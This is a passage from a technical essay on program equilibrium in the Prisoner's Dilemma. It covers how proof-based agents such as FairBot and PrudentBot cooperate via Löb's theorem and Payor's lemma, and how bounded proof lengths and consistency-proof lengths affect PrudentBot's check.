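The post suggests that the two players can use different theories, but their weak theories must match, at least within the sequence PA+n. Suppose Alice's weak theory is PA, Bob's is PA+1, and both cooperate. Then Alice's strong search has found a proof that Bob cooperates, and PA+1 can verify that proof. PA+1 can also prove that Alice's weak search fails, because a PA proof that Bob cooperates would yield a PA proof that PA+1 is consistent, which is impossible if PA is consistent. PA+1 therefore proves that Alice cooperates, so Bob's weak search succeeds and he defects, contradicting the assumption that both cooperate.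 TwoTheoryBots therefore also split into cliques by weak theory.

### Cooperation through Payor's lemma

Andrew Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) derives cooperation from a lemma by James Payor. The lemma says that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. Its proof is short:

1. PA proves x → (□x → x), which is a tautology.
2. So PA proves □x → □(□x → x).
3. Together with the assumption, this gives a PA proof of □x → x.
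4. Since PA proves that sentence, PA also proves □(□x → x).
5. By the assumption again, PA proves x.

Critch applies the lemma to groups. Let E be "everyone cooperates". Each agent has its own theory, which may be any extension of PA, and cooperates if that theory proves that if every agent's theory proves E, then E is true. Together, these rules have the form of the lemma's assumption, with "every agent's theory proves" in place of the box, so E follows. Critch counts about six lines of logic for this argument, compared with about 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

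The agents' theories can thus differ in strength, but this was already true of FairBots. The theorem also doesn't exclude CooperateBot. It requires only that each agent cooperate when its condition holds, and CooperateBot meets this requirement because it always cooperates. So if one member of the group is a CooperateBot, the others still cooperate with it.

With two players, Payor's condition turns out to describe FairBot. Let A be "the first player cooperates" and B "the second player cooperates", and suppose the first player follows the rule A ↔ □(□A → B). In a comment under Critch's post, Payor shows that A is then equivalent to □B:

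- If □B holds, then □(□A → B) holds too, since a proof of B is enough to prove the conditional. So A is true.
- If A is true, a proof of □A → B exists. A is itself a claim that a proof exists, so PA can confirm it, which gives □A and then □□A. Combining these proofs gives □B.

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) explains the rule in plain English. A player betrays another if it defects even though there is a proof that the other cooperates. A fair player defects if and only if it can't rule out that its opponent will betray it. Fair players never betray anyone, so two players who know each other to be fair cooperate. This is easier to follow than the Löbian circle, but the essay acknowledges that proving the two definitions of fairness equivalent still requires Löb's theorem. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, a 2023 follow-up, presents five related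 designs, but Payor later noted that their core mechanism also echoes Löb's theorem.

### A PrudentBot in Payor's style

In March 2026, commenters under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* tried to build a PrudentBot on this basis. One proposed SharkBot, which adds to Payor's condition a test of whether the opponent would respond to SharkBot's own provable defection. The proposer was "pretty sure" that it cooperates with itself and with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot. The essay's author suggested a simpler design, which considers the opponent's response both to a proof that the agent cooperates and to a proof that it defects. With P for "the agent cooperates" and Q for "the opponent cooperates", the rule is

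P ↔ □(□P → Q) ∧ □(□¬P → ¬Q).

The author later found that the match with FairBot needs a consistency assumption inside the simulated reasoning. PA doesn't supply one there, and the author wrote that this "seems fatal". Another participant doubted that the approach would let the agent cooperate with itself.

The formula justifies both worries. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove both P and ¬P, and the two conditionals would then require the opponent to both cooperate and defect, which is impossible. A PA proof of both conditionals would therefore give a PA proof that PA is consistent. No such proof exists, so this agent defects against everyone, including a copy of itself.

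Moving the second conditional to PA+1, as in the original PrudentBot, causes the opposite problem. The agent defects only when a proof search fails, and PA+1 can prove that PA never proves such a failure. PA+1 therefore refutes the premise □¬P, which proves the second conditional whatever the opponent does. The test then excludes no opponents, so the agent is FairBot again. The original PrudentBot avoids this by testing the opponent against DefectBot, whose defection PA can prove.

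The rank 0 theorem predicts these failures. Barasz and colleagues show that a modal agent gains nothing from a formula that also mentions its own actions, because an equivalent formula without them always exists. An agent whose rule mentions only P and Q therefore has rank 0, and can't both cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot. This also applies to SharkBot, so it can't have all the properties its proposer expected.

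A more distant hope is to replace proof with probability. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) criticizes cooperation based on Löb's theorem for being very sensitive to the players' proof strength, although the choice between two theories should hardly matter to an agent that considers both almost certainly sound. The essay argues that Löb's theorem can't carry over to probabilities, because an agent can be confident that its belief about x is accurate while thinking x unlikely. Payor's lemma looks more adaptable, but the essay doesn't give a decision procedure. Such a procedure would address the source of the asymmetry, because PrudentBot(0,1) treats the consistency of PA+1 as unproved, however likely it is.

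### Opponents that simulate

Some opponents pass PrudentBot's check without an appeal to consistency. Caspar Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* considers the ε-grounded Fair Bot, which cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. This randomness stops two such programs from simulating each other forever.

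The ε-grounded Fair Bot defects against DefectBot with probability 1−ε. The original PrudentBot would reject it because that defection isn't certain. Oesterheld therefore changes the second condition to require a PA+1 proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The ε-grounded Fair Bot meets this condition if θ ≤ 1−ε. A proof in PA is enough to show this, because the defection follows from running DefectBot's code, not from a failed proof search.

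Once the modified check is satisfied, PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that the simulating program cooperates. The simulating program cooperates if PrudentBot does, because it either cooperates at random or copies PrudentBot's action. PA can therefore prove that if the simulating program provably cooperates, then it cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the simulating program cooperates, so both programs cooperate. None of these steps depends on PrudentBot's levels, so the same argument works for every PrudentBot(m,n) with the modified check.

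Oesterheld proves that the modified PrudentBot, FairBot, the ε-grounded Fair Bot and a proof-based program similar to Payor's all cooperate with one another when θ ≤ 1−ε and ε ≤ 2/3. In each pairing, neither player could do better by switching programs. The limit on ε ensures that defecting brings no gain. With the payoffs used here, a program that always defects averages 3ε points against the ε-grounded Fair Bot, which is at most the 2 points for mutual cooperation when ε ≤ 2/3.

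A programmer worried that their agent's proof system is too strong for PrudentBot to verify the agent's behavior could instead submit a program that simulates its opponent. That program would cooperate with CooperateBot, which PrudentBot was designed to exploit, and would lose ε points on average to DefectBot. It would also have to run its opponent's entire proof search, which may never end unless the opponent limits the length of the proofs it checks.

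## What happens when proofs have a maximum length?

The agents considered so far search through infinitely many possible proofs, so a search that finds nothing never ends. A program that has to halt needs a *proof budget* k, the maximum length of the proofs it considers. Length means the number of symbols, not lines, because a single line could be too long for any computer to store.

Limiting proof length changes the difficulty with PrudentBot's check. PA can't prove that an unlimited search for a proof in PA fails, but it can prove that a search up to length k fails, because there are only finitely many candidate proofs to examine. However, the proof that the search fails may itself be longer than k.

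### FairBot with a budget

FairBot_k is FairBot limited to proofs of at most k symbols. If k is tiny, FairBot_k defects even against CooperateBot, because every proof that CooperateBot cooperates is longer than k symbols. Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate once k is large enough.

The result rests on a version of Löb's theorem for short proofs. Let □_k φ mean "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", and let p(k) be a sentence that mentions the number k. In the form FairBot needs, the theorem is that if PA proves □_k p(k) → p(k) for all k at once, then p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for every k above some threshold.

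For two FairBots, p(k) is the statement "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy". FairBot_k cooperates if p(k) has a proof within k symbols, so PA proves that the existence of such a proof implies p(k). By the theorem, p(k) then has a proof that both searches find.

Critch's argument uses a sentence ψ(k) that refers to itself: "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". The limit g(k) grows faster than log k but much more slowly than k.

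1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. A second proof can confirm that the first exists, and the two combine into a proof of p(k) that fits within k symbols if k is large.
2. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) is then true. This establishes ψ(k), by one argument that covers all large k.
3. To prove ψ(k) for a particular k, one only has to insert that number into the general argument, which takes about log k symbols.
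4. For large k this is less than g(k), so the condition in ψ(k) holds and p(k) follows.

The proof of cooperation is therefore very short compared with the budget. For k = 10^100, writing k takes 101 digits.

The first step assumes that confirming a proof doesn't take vastly more symbols than the proof itself. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, assume that it takes at most a constant multiple of the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for the system they formalized in Lean. This is enough because the argument only requires confirming very short proofs. Proving the bound was still the largest part of their work, at about 96,000 of 159,000 lines.

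It is still unknown how large k must be, and Levine lists finding an explicit threshold for two FairBots as an open problem. Searching for a proof by trying every text in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof, but Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. Two programs that tried the right proof first would cooperate almost immediately.

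The FairBots' budgets don't have to match. Critch's 2016 paper also proves that agents with budgets m and n cooperate if both budgets exceed a common threshold and each includes an allowance for the length of the opponent's code. The theorem applies to any two agents that cooperate whenever there is a short enough proof that their opponent cooperates, so it doesn't cover PrudentBot, which also requires a proof about DefectBot.

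### Does PrudentBot have a bounded version?

Barasz and colleagues stated in 2014 that all their theorems carry over to bounded agents, and in 2016 Critch expected the same of the other modal agents. In 2022, however, Critch and colleagues wrote that it was unclear to them whether existing results in logic were adequate to establish bounded versions of all these agents, and they listed the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as Open Problem 9. They thought a bounded PrudentBot might be easy to design with available methods, or might need a more general theory that keeps track of proof lengths. They were interested partly because, in a population of programs, PrudentBots could drive out CooperateBots and so make it harder for DefectBots to survive.

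Duclaux and colleagues answered this question by writing out a program, PrudentBot(k), that keeps PrudentBot's two conditions but limits each proof to k symbols. Changing k doesn't change the theory, because both proofs are always in the same system S, which is PA with names for the two actions and an axiom about them.

The program exists, but some of its results depend on an unsettled question about proof length. For all sufficiently large k, they are as follows, with PrudentBot(k)'s action first:

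| Opponent | If the required proof fits within k | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot_k (called DupocBot in the paper) | C, C | D, D |
| PrudentBot(k) | C, C | D, D |
| EBot | C, C | D, C |

Against FairBot_k or a copy of itself, PrudentBot(k) needs a certificate that the opponent's search fails when the opponent plays DefectBot. If no such certificate fits within k symbols, the check fails and both players defect. Duclaux and colleagues use the right-hand column in their main analysis, but describe this as a convention, and none of their theorems assumes it.

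The missing proof doesn't always lower PrudentBot(k)'s score. EBot runs its opponent's code and defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. To prove that EBot will cooperate, PrudentBot(k) has to prove that it would defect against DefectBot, which requires proving that its own search would fail. Without that proof, PrudentBot(k) defects while EBot cooperates, so PrudentBot(k) gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get for mutual cooperation.

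### How long is a proof that a search fails?

S cannot always certify a failed search of length k within k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program they call AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. AntiBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

If AntiBot found such a proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. Since S is sound, the search fails and AntiBot defects. Suppose S could certify every failed search within k symbols. It would then have a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot's search fails and AntiBot therefore defects. But AntiBot was searching for such a proof, so its search would have succeeded.

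Some certificates must therefore be longer than the searches they are about. This leaves PrudentBot's case open, because PrudentBot only needs certificates about searches for a proof of one plainly false sentence, "DefectBot cooperates".

The length of those certificates is closely related to the length of a consistency proof. Let Con_S(n) be the sentence "no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a proof of a contradiction slightly shorter than k symbols could be extended to a proof of at most k symbols that DefectBot cooperates. A certificate that no such proof exists therefore also rules out the shorter proof of a contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues checked in Lean that if the required proof fits within k symbols, S proves Con_S(k − O(log k)) in k + O((log k)²) symbols. They call the question of whether S has such short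 consistency proofs the *bounded consistency problem*.

The converse also roughly holds. S has a short proof that DefectBot defects, so a k-symbol proof that it cooperates would yield a proof of a contradiction only slightly longer than k symbols. Showing that S proves no contradiction within that length is enough to show that the search fails.

Logicians have studied the length of these consistency proofs since the 1970s. According to Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), Harvey Friedman proved in 1979 that a theory's shortest proof of its own consistency up to length n has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0. Friedman asked whether a polynomial number of symbols is enough, and Pudlák later showed that it is. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) gives both bounds for PA.

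The lower bound is a finite counterpart of Gödel's second theorem and implies it. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) gives the argument. If a theory proved its own consistency for all lengths at once, substituting any particular n would give a proof of about log n symbols, which is less than the lower bound of n^ε when n is large. The upper bound holds because the theory can define truth for sentences of limited complexity and use this definition to show that no short proof leads to a falsehood, without listing every possible proof.

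These bounds don't settle what PrudentBot(k) does. What Friedman and Pudlák proved is compatible with a certificate of √k symbols, which would fit within the budget, and with one of k² symbols, which wouldn't. Pudlák also reports a lower bound of order n/(log n)² for proof systems with an extra rule that lets a proof name an object it has shown to exist. In such a system the certificate would take up nearly the whole budget or more, so the outcome could depend on details of how one writes and measures proofs. Even the polynomial upper bound may not apply directly to S, because Pudlák lets a proof reuse earlier lines, whereas Duclaux and colleagues count proofs as trees, in which a line used twice must appear twice. Pudlák warns that converting a proof into a tree can make it exponentially longer.

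### A larger budget for the check

The obvious remedy is to allow longer proofs in the check than in the search. Duclaux and colleagues don't examine this, because all proof-based programs in their matches share the same length limit k, but their results and Pudlák's indicate what should happen.

Suppose one PrudentBot has search budget s and check budget c, and its opponent has s′ and c′. For them to cooperate, c must be large enough for a proof that a search of length s′ fails, and c′ must be large enough for a proof that a search of length s fails. These two conditions are the bounded counterpart of the cross-condition on theories. Each agent must also prove, within its search budget, that the other's check succeeds.

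Pudlák's upper bound implies that for PA, a polynomially larger check budget is enough for the certificate. Suppose, for illustration, that a search of length k needs a certificate of k² symbols. An agent with a search budget of a million and a check budget of a trillion could then check any opponent whose search budget is at most a million. It would reject an opponent with a search budget of a billion, because checking that opponent would require a check budget of 10^18.

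Friedman's lower bound guarantees that such rejections occur whatever the certificates' exact length. If an opponent's search budget is large enough compared with an agent's check budget, no certificate fits within the check budget and both agents defect. The asymmetry objection therefore applies to budgets as well as theories. An agent that searches longer is harder for others to check, even if a very short proof would have been enough for it to cooperate.

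A search can prove that the other agent's check succeeds without reproducing the certificate, which may be far longer than the search's length limit. Pudlák (2020), in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories*, discusses theories that extend a weak arithmetic called S^1_2 by finitely many axioms. For these theories, an efficient procedure constructs the consistency proofs, and S^1_2 proves that the procedure works. The search can then insert the relevant number into this general proof, which takes about log n symbols.

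PA isn't a finite extension of this kind, so applying the result to PA is an inference. With an exponentially large check budget, a simpler argument is enough. If PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols, a list that checks every candidate proves Con(n). If it has such a proof, PA proves everything, including Con(n). Either way, Con(n) has a proof within the larger budget, and PA can prove this for all n at once.

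Once both searches can find proofs that the checks succeed, the two PrudentBots behave like FairBots with budgets s and s′. By the bounded Löb theorem, they should then cooperate if both budgets are large enough to include at least a description of the opponent. The papers by Critch, Duclaux and Pudlák prove the main results this argument needs, but don't state this conclusion about PrudentBots.

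### Budgets and theories together

A bounded agent can use PA+1, just as an unbounded one can. Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets "there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget", which is true of their programs because they all use S. PA+1 has PA's consistency as an axiom, so one proof of fixed length shows that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot for every k. Inserting a particular k takes about log k symbols, and PA can also confirm in about log k symbols that this proof in PA+1 exists. The bounded Löb theorem then implies that a bounded version of the original PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot_k and with its own copy for all large k, even with the same budget for both conditions. The assurance from 2014 was right on this point, and the bounded consistency problem arises only because PrudentBot(k) runs its check in the same theory as its search.

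The cost of a check thus depends on both the opponent's budget and its theory:

| Check theory | Opponent's search theory | Shortest certificate for a search of length k |
|---|---|---|
| PA+1 | PA | about log k symbols |
| PA+1 | PA+1 | at least k^ε, at most polynomial in k |
| PA+1 | PA+2 | at most exponential in k, conjectured to exceed every polynomial |

The polynomial bound in the second row holds for what *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) describes as a large class of natural theories. The conjecture in the third row is Pudlák's. He notes that proving conjectures of this kind must be extremely difficult, because a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

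In the unbounded game, PrudentBot(0,1) defects against PrudentBot(1,2) because PA+1 can't prove its own consistency. When proof lengths are limited, PA+1 only has to prove that it has no contradiction up to a certain length, which it can do if the check budget is large enough. The two agents should then cooperate. In general, a sufficiently large check budget should relax the requirement that n ≥ m′+1 to n ≥ m′.

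If PrudentBot(0,1) plays PrudentBot(2,3), even an exponentially large check budget may not be enough for cooperation, because the players' searches must still prove that the check succeeds. The two-case argument no longer works, since a contradiction in PA+2 wouldn't make PA+1 prove everything. To prove that the check succeeds, the search in PA+2 would in effect have to prove PA+2's own consistency up to about the length of that search. Whether such a proof fits within the search budget is again the bounded consistency problem.
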